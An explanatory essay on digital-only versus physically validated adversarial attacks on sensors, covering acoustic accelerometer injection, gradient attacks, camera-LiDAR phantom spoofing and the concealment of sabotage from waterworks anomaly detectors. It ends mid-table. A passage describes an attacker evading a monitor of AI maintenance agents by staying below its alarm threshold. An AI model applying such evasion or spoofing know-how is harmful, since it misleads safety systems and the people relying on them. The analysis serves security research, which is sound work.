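# Digital-only and physically validated adversarial attacks on sensors

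## How a sensor reading is made and where an attacker can enter

An adversarial attack on a sensor is an attempt to make a machine act on a false measurement. The machine may be a car that brakes for what its cameras detect, a drone that uses motion sensors to stay balanced, or a wristband that counts steps. An attack is digital-only if researchers test it only by changing stored or streamed data, and physically validated if they use a physical signal or object to produce the effect through a real sensor.

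An accelerometer is the chip that measures motion in a phone. A researcher who wants to fool a step counter can replace the accelerations in a recorded trace with any numbers she likes and run the counting software on the edited file, which takes minutes. She can also try to make the accelerometer itself produce the false trace, by shaking the phone or playing a sound that makes the chip's moving part vibrate. The software will behave identically on identical traces, but only the second experiment tests whether someone near the phone could carry out the attack. She may find that no shaking or sound produces the trace she typed.

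Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, a 2017 study of accelerometers, shook a chip and played sound at it simultaneously. They put the sensor on a vibrating platform, hung a loudspeaker above it, and found that the two effects simply add up:

ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₁ · sₐ(t)

Here s(t) is the true acceleration, sₐ(t) the false acceleration due to sound, A₁ the factor by which the sound weakens before it reaches the sensor, and ŝ(t) the acceleration the sensor reports. An attacker who edits the file overwrites s(t), whereas sound only adds to it, so an attacker who uses sound to produce a particular trace from a moving device has to account for the device's real motion.

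### The path of a reading

A sensor reading starts with a transducer, which turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. In the common capacitive accelerometer, a tiny mass m sits on springs of stiffness kₛ. When the chip accelerates, the mass shifts by a distance d, which changes a capacitance and with it a voltage. Newton's law (F = ma) and Hooke's law (F = −kₛd) together give a = −kₛd/m. The chip measures displacement and converts it to acceleration, so anything else that displaces the mass will also register as acceleration.

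The voltage is weak and noisy, so an amplifier enlarges it and a filter removes fluctuations faster than the sensor is meant to measure. An analogue-to-digital converter then samples the voltage at fixed intervals and rounds each sample to a number. These stages distort signals that are too strong (saturation) or too fast (aliasing), which sometimes helps an attacker. Firmware, the low-level software on the device, collects the numbers over a digital link and passes them on.

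The next steps depend on the product. In a self-driving car, a model, usually a neural network, finds objects in the data. A tracker links detections of the same object over time, fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, and planning and control software turns the result into steering and braking. A light switch that responds to brightness has none of these stages. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor hardware vulnerabilities, uses such a switch as its example of a naive system, one that reacts directly to the sensor's output.

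A sensor reading can have a valid signature and still be false. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) points out that cryptography can secure the digital link, but nobody can authenticate the measurement itself or the analogue connection before the converter.

### Where an attacker can enter

**Altering an object in the scene.** An attacker can change what is in front of the sensor, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign or an oddly shaped object on the road. The sensor measures what is really there, but the model misreads it. The attacker needs access to the place but not to the device. This was the most common route in *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars. It found that 63.0% of the attacks altered the driving environment, 27.8% targeted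 the sensor, and 11.1% required internal access to the system or its development (the shares overlap slightly). The survey left out papers that changed pixels without arguing that the change was feasible on a road, so the 11.1% is weak evidence of how often researchers write directly to a model's input.

**Sending an in-band signal.** In-band signals are of the kind and range the sensor is built to measure. A LiDAR scanner, for example, measures distance by timing reflected light, and an attacker can send it laser pulses that it registers as its own echoes. An attacker can also send counterfeit satellite signals to a GPS receiver. The attacker has to be within range and have a transmitter that suits the sensor and, for light, a clear line to it. Timing can also matter. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe relay attacks on LiDAR as a race between the false pulse and the true reflection.

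**Sending an out-of-band signal.** Out-of-band signals fall outside the kind or range of energy a sensor is built to measure, yet still alter its output. Xiao and colleagues divide them into out-of-range and cross-field signals. Out-of-range signals are the right kind of energy at the wrong strength or frequency, such as ultrasound played at a microphone made for speech. Cross-field signals are the wrong kind of energy, such as sound that moves an accelerometer's mass, laser light on a microphone, or radio waves that a circuit's wires pick up like an antenna. The attacker must get a signal to the device and, for many of these attacks, must have studied an identical one beforehand. Trippel and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who never touches the target or sees its digitised readings, but can take apart an identical device and learn how it responds to sound.

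In-band and out-of-band attacks of this sort both count as hardware injection, in which an attacker sends a physical signal into a real sensor to change its output.

Definitions of in-band and out-of-band differ between papers. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, call a false signal in-band if it shares a frequency band with the legitimate one. They therefore list as in-band a 2013 attack that used electromagnetic interference to trick cardiac devices into delivering shocks. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite the same attack as out-of-band because they put electromagnetic signals in that class when the signals enter a system through wiring that was not intended as an antenna. Both labels are valid. A designer can use the frequency to judge whether a filter could remove the signal, but the kind of energy matters more for feasibility because it determines what the attacker has to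 carry. The kind-and-range definition takes this into account.

**Tampering with the circuit.** An attacker who has the device can open it and alter the electronics between the transducer and the converter. Barua and Al Faruque exclude this from their attack model, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen rule out any direct physical access. Some attacks are hard to place in this scheme. Shen and colleagues record one that sticks a translucent film on a camera lens, which requires touching the device briefly but not opening it. Interference sent through a shared power cable reaches the circuit without the attacker touching the device.

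**Writing to the data after digitisation.** Malware on the car's computer can replace the sensor readings. Researchers who edit a model's input assume an attacker with equivalent power. This assumption is called direct input access, meaning that the attacker can write any values into the data the model reads. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists a broader capability, "testing data control", defined as adding perturbations to a deployed model's inputs. This definition covers both stickers and malware, so it can't be used to determine what access a given attack requires.

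Direct input access is hard to get in practice because the attacker must already have broken into the machine. An attacker with that access may also have simpler options than crafting an adversarial sensor reading. Shen and colleagues note that a compromised program in some driving systems can modify the messages that pass between components. An intruder there might forge the list of detected objects instead.

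### Perturbation, knowledge and success

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input that an attacker chooses to make the model err. Given a true reading x and a model M, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes M(x + δ) wrong, or equal to one particular wrong answer, often while keeping δ small under some measure of distance. Image researchers use a small δ as a proxy for a change that people will not notice. That reason mostly doesn't apply to an accelerometer, because nobody watches its trace. A small δ may also be physically impossible to produce even when a large one is easy.

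Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, but for sensors, practicality also depends on what the attacker can access. A black-box attack may still assume that the attacker can write arbitrary values into the model's input, which is one of the least practical assumptions in the field.

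Papers also differ in what they apply the terms "black-box" and "white-box" to. Xiao and colleagues use them to describe the attacker's knowledge of the sensor. Their survey classes ultrasonic attacks on microphones as black-box because nearly all microphones share the weakness, and acoustic attacks on motion sensors as white-box because the attacker must know the particular sensor's resonant frequency. An attack can therefore be black-box with respect to the model and white-box with respect to the sensor, so readers have to check which one a paper's label refers to.

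Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its stated effect. To interpret it, a reader needs to know both the effect and what counts as a trial. For example, an attack that makes a detector miss a stop sign in 90% of video frames might still leave enough frames with the sign detected for the car to stop. Some percentages that look like success rates measure something else. Trippel and colleagues report that 75% of accelerometers were vulnerable to false fluctuating readings, but this is the share of sensor models affected (15 of 20), not the probability that a single attempt will work.

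A system-level effect is a change in what the whole product does, such as a missed stop, rather than in one model's output. Trippel and colleagues produced one using only sound, which added false steps to a Fitbit at a rate of 3,000 an hour.

### Four claims and the tests that bear on them

Authors who report an attack may be making any of four claims, each of which calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What remains open |
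|---|---|---|
| The model errs on these numbers | Run the model on edited data | Whether any sensor would output the numbers |
| A sensor could report these numbers | Check them against the sensor's limits, or reproduce them in a faithful simulation or on a real sensor | Whether an attacker could bring them about |
| This attacker can cause them | Use a physical signal or object on a real sensor, with stated equipment, distance and access | What the product does with the false reading |
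| The product then behaves dangerously | Try the attack on the complete product, or on a simulation that includes its control loop | How far the result carries beyond the conditions of the test |

Getting from the first claim to the third is hard because the attacker has to work backwards from the numbers a digital experiment produces, x + δ, to a physical signal or object that makes the sensor output them. There may be none. Shen and colleagues call this the inverse-feature mapping problem. An attacker's feasible set is all the false readings that the attacker can cause with stated equipment and access. It lies inside the larger set of everything the sensor could report, so proving the third claim also proves the second, but not the reverse. For example, a microphone can output its owner's voice ordering a purchase, but physical feasibility depends on whether a stranger across the street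 can make it do so.

The third claim also depends on whether the experimenters had only the access they assume an attacker would have. *Injected and Delivered* (2018), a later study of acoustic attacks on motion sensors, criticises the biasing experiments of Trippel and colleagues for using exposed sensors wired to a hobbyist circuit board, which gave the attacker access to the sampling process and the live readings. The criticism seems fair for the bench tests, though Trippel and colleagues went on to attack finished products. *Injected and Delivered* tested sensors inside 25 devices. Sound affected 23 of them, and 17 were open to what the study calls implicit control, in which the false readings steer the system that relies on them. In the other six affected devices, the sound disturbed the readings without giving that control.

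The fourth claim has the least evidence. Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the work they surveyed, most of it from 2021 or earlier, included any system-level test. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. They then ran stop-sign attacks in simulation under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The detector results often contradicted the results for the whole driving system.

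Sensor errors may have little effect on the system as a whole. A detector may miss an object that is still too far away to matter, or the tracker may keep following the object through a few frames of bad detections. Feedback control compensates for some false readings much as it does for gusts of wind. Xiao and colleagues report that drone flight controllers tolerate most of the rapid oscillations that sound induces in a gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation.

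The same machinery can also make an attack worse. A camera stabiliser that corrects for movement that never happened adds shake. A small steady error in a gyroscope's rotation rate adds up over time to a large error in heading. Sensor fusion, the defence that attack papers most often recommend, can also be exploited. Xiao and colleagues describe a driving system that normally weighed GPS against LiDAR and inertial sensors, but let GPS dominate whenever the other two were uncertain. At those moments, a false GPS signal could take over the car's estimate of its position.

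## Experiments that write directly to the model's input

The standard digital experiment gives the attacker direct input access and limits only the size of the change. A researcher takes a recorded reading x with its correct label y, and a trained model with parameters θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training lowers the loss; the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises it most:

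maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The number ε, the attacker's budget, is the largest change allowed, as measured by the norm ‖·‖. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the ℓ₀ norm is the number of values changed. For time series, *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) combines two limits that, like the norm limits, don't depend on how a sensor works: the share of time steps the attacker may alter and the largest change at each step.

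### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to search for δ is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only the model's gradients. The gradient gives, for each number in the input, the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget the search runs as follows:

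1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the input.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any number that has moved further than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then restart from other random points and keep the worst result.

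One round is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient and Π is the projection.

Suppose an accelerometer outputs four readings, x = (0.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.0), and a crude activity detector adds up the squared differences between neighbours:

s = (x₂ − x₁)² + (x₃ − x₂)² + (x₄ − x₃)²

The detector outputs "walking" if s is at least 0.3 and "still" otherwise. The attacker wants "still", so the loss is −s. The attack starts at x, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.2.

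| Stage | Trace | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.0) | 1.52 | walking |
| After round 1 | (0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.56 | walking |
| Round 2, before projection | (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.08 | over budget |
| Round 2, after projection | (0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.26 | still |

The third reading goes up in the first round and down in the second, because its neighbours have moved and the gradient has changed sign. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the whole budget in the initial direction. Here it would produce (0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3), with s = 0.32, and the detector would still output "walking".

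Nobody can be sure that a search for the worst perturbation of a neural network's input has found it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient attacks rarely miss a much worse perturbation. They then trained networks on the perturbations the search found, and these networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small photographs against the strongest attacks the team tried. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 other defences that turned out to be weaker than first reported once someone attacked them properly.

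### A digital-only study of Wi-Fi sensing

People moving through a room change how Wi-Fi signals travel across it, and a receiver can record those changes on dozens of frequencies at once. Models use these recordings to recognise what someone is doing or who they are. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) attacked five kinds of model on four public datasets, two recorded in a laboratory and two in everyday environments with commercial devices. They changed the data after the receiver extracted it and before it reached the model, without sending anything over the air.

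They set the perturbation budget relative to the strength of the recorded signal. At 40 dB, the tightest setting, the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm is 1% of the signal's; at 20 dB it is 10%, and at 5 dB about 56%. Each attack ran for 100 steps from five random starts. An attack on activity recognition succeeded if the model predicted any wrong activity, while an attack on identification had to make it predict a particular wrong person, which is harder. They also repeated every attack with constraints that smooth the perturbation over time and spread it across neighbouring frequencies and antennas, as a real radio channel would.

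| Task and data | Success without constraints | Success with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, laboratory | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Activity, everyday | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identity, laboratory | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| Identity, everyday | 2.2% | 5.4% |

These averages cover all five models and four budgets, but success on the laboratory activity data ranged from 4.2% against the simplest network to 60.6% against the most vulnerable one.

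The last row looks wrong because every perturbation that satisfies the constraints also lies within the plain budget, so an attacker without constraints should do at least as well. Gilmer and colleagues call such a result hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The rise from 2.2% to 5.4% is small compared with the differences between settings, but it suggests that the unconstrained search missed some successful perturbations. A low success rate in this kind of experiment is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

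Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that unconstrained attacks drastically overestimate real-world vulnerability. The fall in activity recognition makes that plausible, but the constraints are a mathematical approximation of the radio channel, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet checked these constraints against recordings of real wireless attacks. The true over-the-air rate could be higher or lower than 19.3%.

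An attacker who tailors a perturbation to a finished recording also knows how the movement ends before altering its beginning, which no transmitter in the room could do. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) makes this criticism of rival methods, which process a whole activity at once and so can concentrate their power on the moments that matter most. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also tested universal perturbations, a single fixed pattern added to every recording, which an attacker could prepare in advance. At 10 dB and without constraints, these still succeeded in 59.1% of laboratory trials and 72.3% of everyday ones. With constraints, the rates fell to 30.3% and 20.5%. The constrained rates are probably the study's most relevant figures for an attacker outside the machine, although they too come from edited files.

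### What carries over to a physical attack

Let S be the set of perturbations the search covers, and F the feasible set, written as changes to x. If F lies inside S, the worst perturbation in F can't be worse than the worst in S:

max over F of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max over S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

A model that withstands every perturbation in S therefore withstands every physical attack in F. However, a successful attack in S doesn't show that a physical attack would succeed, because the perturbation that fooled the model may be one that no attacker can physically produce.

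The activity detector shows how large the difference can be. Projected gradient descent fooled it with changes of at most 0.3. But suppose a physical attacker's sound can only shift all four readings by the same amount. The detector uses only the differences between readings, so no such shift changes s, however loud the sound, and the attacker can't fool the detector.

If F reaches outside S, robustness within S doesn't establish robustness to the attacks in F either. With a budget of 0.1, the lowest s that any perturbation can achieve is 0.96, so the detector is robust to every perturbation within that budget. But an attacker who can lower just the second reading from 1.0 to 0.2 brings s down to 0.24, and the detector outputs "still". Many physical attacks on cameras also make larger changes than a small budget allows. A patch on a sign completely changes a few hundred pixels, and a blinding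 light changes almost every pixel in the image.

Real models fail in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues, which no one had yet broken within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. They altered the background around each digit without regard to that limit, and accuracy fell to 0%, though a person could still read every digit. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, taking a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports a similar failure in face recognition. When the attacker could change the pixels inside an eyeglass frame without such a limit, models trained against small perturbations fell below 40% accuracy. Randomised smoothing, a defence with a mathematical guarantee for small changes, fell below 20%. Researchers edited pixels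 in both tests, so neither is a physical attack, but the results show that a guarantee for small changes gives little protection against an attacker who can make large ones.

For the same reason, the term "worst case" can mislead. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026), a study of models that turn brain signals into commands, defends white-box testing as a benchmark for worst-case vulnerability. White-box testing does give the attacker full knowledge of the model, but it doesn't show the most that an attacker's equipment could do. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes go further and call their digital test a strict upper bound on what an attacker could do. That would be true only if the search always found the strongest attack and no transmitter could exceed the budget.

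### The dispute over the rules

Gilmer and colleagues wrote the best-known criticism of this experiment. They found nearly the same rules in more than fifty papers on defences: the attacker receives a random example, may change it by no more than ε, and wins if the model errs. Many of the papers justified the work as security research, but Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether anyone would attack a system under those rules.

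"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" considers what real attackers must preserve and finds no compelling case in which their changes had to be indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match needs the picture to stay watchable, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with obvious cropping. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

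Defence papers most often gave the example of a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works on every model. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows them over. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary example wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they make the model slightly less accurate on ordinary data.

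These are all reasons to think the norm limit is too strict on the attacker. For sensors it is also too loose, because it allows tiny changes that no sound, light or radio signal could produce. Gilmer and colleagues mention physical constraints only briefly, as a separate matter that depends on the application. No choice of ε fixes both problems, since a larger value allows more physically impossible perturbations and a smaller one excludes more of the patches and glare.

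Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly disagrees. He argues that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, as is possible with small perturbations. He would weight accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

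In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow and colleagues (2019) accept that a limit on the perturbation's norm represents real threats poorly. They defend it because it is precise enough for others to check a claim of robustness, and because looking for worst cases is also useful outside security, for finding rare failures that random testing would probably miss. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials, but an adversarial search can look for it directly.

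They also make the stronger claim that, although robustness to small perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, a model that lacks the first "almost certainly" lacks the second. That seems right for an attacker who can post any image online, because such an attacker can make the small changes and many larger ones. It doesn't follow for sensors, because the attacker whose sound shifts every reading equally is realistic, and the detector is completely robust to that attacker despite failing the digital test.

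A third reply, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), provides the real case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. It attacks ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An ad network can download the blocker and study its classifier, must get a particular advertisement past it, and doesn't want the user to notice anything odd. Tramèr and colleagues call the standard rules "entirely appropriate" here, and their perturbed images and page content misled seven ad detectors with success rates of 100%. This is a good answer to the original criticism, but it is of limited help to sensor research because the ad network's pixels reach the classifier as data without passing through a camera.

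### When the attacker really can write the data

In some sensor systems, an attacker can write directly to the model's input. In a factory or a power grid, for example, hundreds of sensors may send their readings over a network to one central model that detects faults. An attacker who has taken over some of those sensors can send any numbers they like, which engineers call false data injection. The attacker doesn't need a loudspeaker or a laser, and the numbers have to be ones a transducer could have produced only if someone checks.

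For such a system, the digital experiment is close to a trial of the attack itself, provided the researcher limits the attacker to sensors they could plausibly control. Researchers often omit this limit, and *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) criticises earlier work for assuming unlimited access or an unlimited budget. The models it attacks assess each sensor partly from its neighbours' readings, so an attacker might hide a fault at one sensor by falsifying others nearby. The feasible set is easy to define here, because the attacker can write any value to the captured channels and cannot change the rest. Limiting the size of the changes can also make sense, since a sudden jump might trigger an alarm.

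The case for direct input access depends on which device the attacker controls. An attacker who has captured a sensor controls some of the model's input but not its decision, so a crafted reading may be the best option available. An attacker on the computer that runs the model could forge the output instead. That weakens the case in Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, who place their attacker on the device that does the classifying and mention malware and hardware Trojans (malicious circuits hidden in a chip) as ways to gain access. Such an attacker might still alter the radio data to avoid detection if someone compares the raw data with the model's decisions, but a paper that relies on that reason should say who makes the comparison.

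### A hardware attack tested on recorded data

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose an attack that requires two hardware devices, but they test it without any hardware. The target is a car that combines camera and LiDAR data before detecting objects. This fusion should protect the car when only one sensor is attacked, because the false object will be missing from the other sensor's data, so Khan and Hasan propose attacking both at once. An infrared laser would project a pattern onto the road for the camera, and a second device would inject matching false points into the LiDAR, so that the data from both sensors would show the same nonexistent pedestrian or car.

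The researchers took cars and pedestrians from some scenes in KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and inserted them into 400 others. Each object was added as a patch in the camera image and a cluster of points in the LiDAR data, at a plausible spot 20 to 40 metres ahead. They then ran a detector based on PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in LiDAR points. A trial succeeded if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. Of the 400 trials, 342 (85.5%) succeeded: 176 of 200 for cars and 166 of 200 for pedestrians.

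This shows that if both sensors output data resembling a real pedestrian, the detector will usually report a pedestrian, which is roughly what it is designed to do. Khan and Hasan don't report how often the same detector finds genuine cars and pedestrians at these distances, so the 85.5% may reflect its ordinary accuracy more than a weakness in fusion.

Their main claim is that the attack defeats the fusion because the sensors agree. To support this, they would have needed to insert the LiDAR points and the camera patch separately and show that the detector rejected each one alone. They report neither test. In their illustration of the LiDAR half of the attack, a phantom pedestrian appears once the false points are inserted, so it is unclear whether the camera patch contributed anything.

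The physical claim rests on earlier work by others, who attacked cameras and LiDARs separately. Khan and Hasan call their simulation "outcome-equivalent", but showing equivalence would take a hardware test. Their script placed the patch and the points using the dataset's own calibration data, while a roadside attacker would have to estimate how the car's camera and LiDAR line up. The attacker would also have to deliver both signals within the same cycle of the fusion software, a window of tens of milliseconds, and keep them aligned as the car moves. The laser's pattern would have to look enough like a pedestrian on real asphalt in daylight. Others have since measured some of what injected LiDAR points can look like on a moving car.

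Khan and Hasan acknowledge most of this, saying that their validation relies on digital simulation and that building the hardware is the critical next step. But their abstract presents the 85.5% as the success rate of "coordinated spoofing", and someone who reads only the abstract could mistake it for the chance that two devices on an overpass would make a car detect a phantom pedestrian. The experiment doesn't estimate that chance. It is more useful as a screening test, because if the detector had missed a perfect copy of a pedestrian in both sensors' data, there would have been little reason to build equipment to produce an imperfect one.

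## Limiting digital attacks to what the sensor can report

A researcher can check without hardware whether a sensor could output the numbers that fooled a model. The check uses sensor bounds, the limits on what a sensor can report, many of which appear in its data sheet. Each bound is a constraint on the altered reading x′ = x + δ. Projected gradient descent can enforce the constraint by projection, which replaces a reading that violates it with the nearest one that satisfies it.

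| Bound | Constraint on x′ | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Range | r_min ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ r_max for every value i | Move values outside the range to the nearest limit |
| Resolution | x′ᵢ = r_min + kq, where q is the step size and k a whole number | Round to the nearest step |
| Sampling rate | One value every 1/fₛ seconds | Edit only the values the sensor produced, then repeat any resampling |
| Bandwidth | Little or nothing in x′ above the cut-off frequency f_c | Remove the higher frequencies |
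| Relations between channels | Ax′ = c, or g(x′) ≤ b | Find the nearest set of readings that satisfies the relation |

The sampling rate is easy to overlook because software often resamples data before a model reads it. If a sensor produces 50 values a second and the model expects 100, the software fills in every second value from its neighbours. An attack on the resampled data can change the filled-in values independently of their neighbours, which no change to the sensor's output could do. Some sensors also have geometric bounds, such as a LiDAR, which can report points only along the directions it scans.

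*ConAML* (2020), a study of attacks on industrial systems, expresses relations between channels as linear equations and inequalities that the attacker's altered readings must satisfy. Suppose one ammeter measures the current into a junction and two others measure the currents out, so that I₁ − I₂ − I₃ = 0. An attack step that produces (10.6, 6.0, 4.0) breaks the equation by 0.6. The projection spreads the correction equally over the three meters and gives (10.4, 6.2, 4.2). An attacker who controls only one of the meters can't change its reading without breaking the equation.

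However, an ammeter can report a current that is inconsistent with the other two readings. An accelerometer with a range of ±2 g will never output 5 g, whatever an attacker does to it, but the junction equation is only guaranteed to hold for accurate readings. The attacker has to satisfy the equation only if someone compares the meters, and *ConAML* imposes it to avoid detection.

### Changes smaller than one step

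A 12-bit accelerometer can output 2¹² = 4,096 different values. Over a range of −2 g to +2 g, the step between adjacent values is 4/4,096 ≈ 0.00098 g. The largest rounding error is half a step, or about 0.00049 g, according to the formula in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019).

If a digital attack changes a recorded reading by 0.0004 g, rounding always restores the original value, because that value was already on a step. Rounding therefore removes an attack made up entirely of such changes, even if the attack fooled the model before rounding.

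A physical signal of the same size would not always disappear, because it adds to the acceleration before the converter rounds it. If the true acceleration is equally likely to be anywhere between two steps, an extra 0.0004 g leaves the output unchanged about 59% of the time and raises it by one step the other 41%, so the average shift over many readings is still 0.0004 g. A model that looks for a pattern in a few readings will probably miss this shift, but navigation software that adds up thousands of accelerations to estimate speed will accumulate it. Rounding the altered reading is correct, but it doesn't show that physical signals smaller than a step are harmless.

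### Enforcing the limits during the search

The quickest way to keep a digital attack within the sensor's bounds is to run an ordinary attack and clip or round the result at the end. This can make the attack fail, because it may depend on the changes that clipping or rounding removes.

Suppose a fall detector takes two readings from an accelerometer with a range of ±2 g and raises an alarm if 3x₁ + x₂ is at least 7. The true readings are (1.9, 0.5), which give 6.2. An attacker wants to cause a false alarm and can change the readings by at most 0.6 in ℓ₂ norm. The first reading counts three times as much as the second, so a search that ignores the range changes mostly the first reading and ends at (2.47, 0.69), with a score of 8.10. Clipping the first reading to 2.0 afterwards lowers the score to 6.69, which is too low to raise the alarm.

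If the search instead clips after every step, the first reading stops at 2.0 and the second keeps rising. With steps of length 0.2, the eighth step reaches (2.0, 1.006), which scores just over 7 and is still within the budget. The researcher who clipped only at the end would have missed this in-range attack and reported that the detector was safe.

When there are several constraints, enforcing one can break another. Removing high frequencies from a clipped trace can push its peaks back over the limit, and rescaling a rounded trace to fit the budget moves its values off the sensor's steps. One remedy is to repeat the projections until every constraint holds. An attack then counts as a success only if the model errs on the final trace. Rounding also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the search has to update an unrounded copy of the trace.

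*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less often an attack succeeds when its search ignores constraints. The attacks targeted classifiers trained on data from a water treatment plant and a water distribution plant, and counted as successful only if the classifier erred and the altered readings satisfied a constraint. The paper's method adds a penalty for each violation and increases it for as long as the violation persists. It succeeded in 91.2% of cases on the treatment plant and 25.6% on the distribution plant. With the same limit on the size of the perturbation, projected gradient descent without the constraint succeeded in 32.8% and 1.0%, so running that attack and discarding the impossible results would have understated the danger to both plants.

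The constraint was quite weak. Nishad and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of all the readings that stays near zero in normal operation, and required the altered readings to keep that sum below its average plus one standard deviation. Many relations between sensors could fail while the sum stayed low. The team also imposed no range or resolution limits on the two plants' data. They don't report how often projected gradient descent fooled the classifiers before the constraint check, so their figures don't show how much the constraint reduced success.

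Gopalakrishnan and Hailes make that comparison in their Wi-Fi experiments, though their constraints mostly limit how abruptly a perturbation varies. The constraints halved average attack success on the laboratory activity data and made attacks slower to compute. Against one model on the everyday data, success fell from 98.4% to 30.3%, while the time to craft each perturbation rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds. For attacks prepared on one model and tried on another, average success on activity recognition fell from 8.8% to 3.5% in the laboratory and from 14.4% to 5.0% in everyday settings.

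Part of the fall in success rate may come from how Gopalakrishnan and Hailes enforced the constraints. A true projection doesn't change a perturbation that already satisfies the constraints. They instead blur the perturbation at every step of the search, even when it is already smooth, so a long search may produce a perturbation smoother than a radio channel requires. If so, their constrained success rates are too low.

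A similar problem affects the "attack margin" that *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) proposes. The margin is the fraction by which a conservation rule reduces the worst damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm. It is 0 if the rule makes no difference and close to 1 if the rule prevents nearly all of that damage. But the worst damage is estimated with a gradient search, which may miss stronger attacks. The study calls the resulting lower bound conservative, although it can understate the damage a defender faces. If the rule also makes the search harder, the margin will exaggerate the protection.

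A digital attack may also have to avoid triggering an alarm. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance and tests it against an attacker who shifts a model's prediction as far as possible while keeping the monitor's score below its alarm threshold at every step. The attacker accepts a smaller shift to stay undetected.

### Hiding sabotage at a waterworks

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who is already manipulating a water system and wants to hide the effects. Controllers at each site send sensor readings to a central computer, where a neural network trained on normal operation reconstructs them. Large reconstruction errors trigger an alarm. The attacker intercepts the messages and rewrites the readings on certain channels,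 which is a limited form of false data injection.

The team used a simulated water network with 43 variables and recordings from WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore with 82 sensors in the stages they studied. They compared three ways to hide the sabotage:

- A replay attack substitutes readings from the same time on an earlier, normal day.
- An iterative attack uses full knowledge of the detector. It finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from that sensor's normal operating range, keeps the best and repeats.
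- A learning-based attack needs no knowledge of the detector's internals. A second neural network, trained on intercepted normal traffic, rewrites the readings. The attacker then rounds on/off values to whole numbers and sets a pump's speed to zero if the pump is off.

The attacker wants low recall, which is the share of time steps during the sabotage that the detector flags. On WADI, recall was 0.68 without concealment.

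| Sensors the attacker could alter (WADI) | Replay | Iterative | Learning-based |
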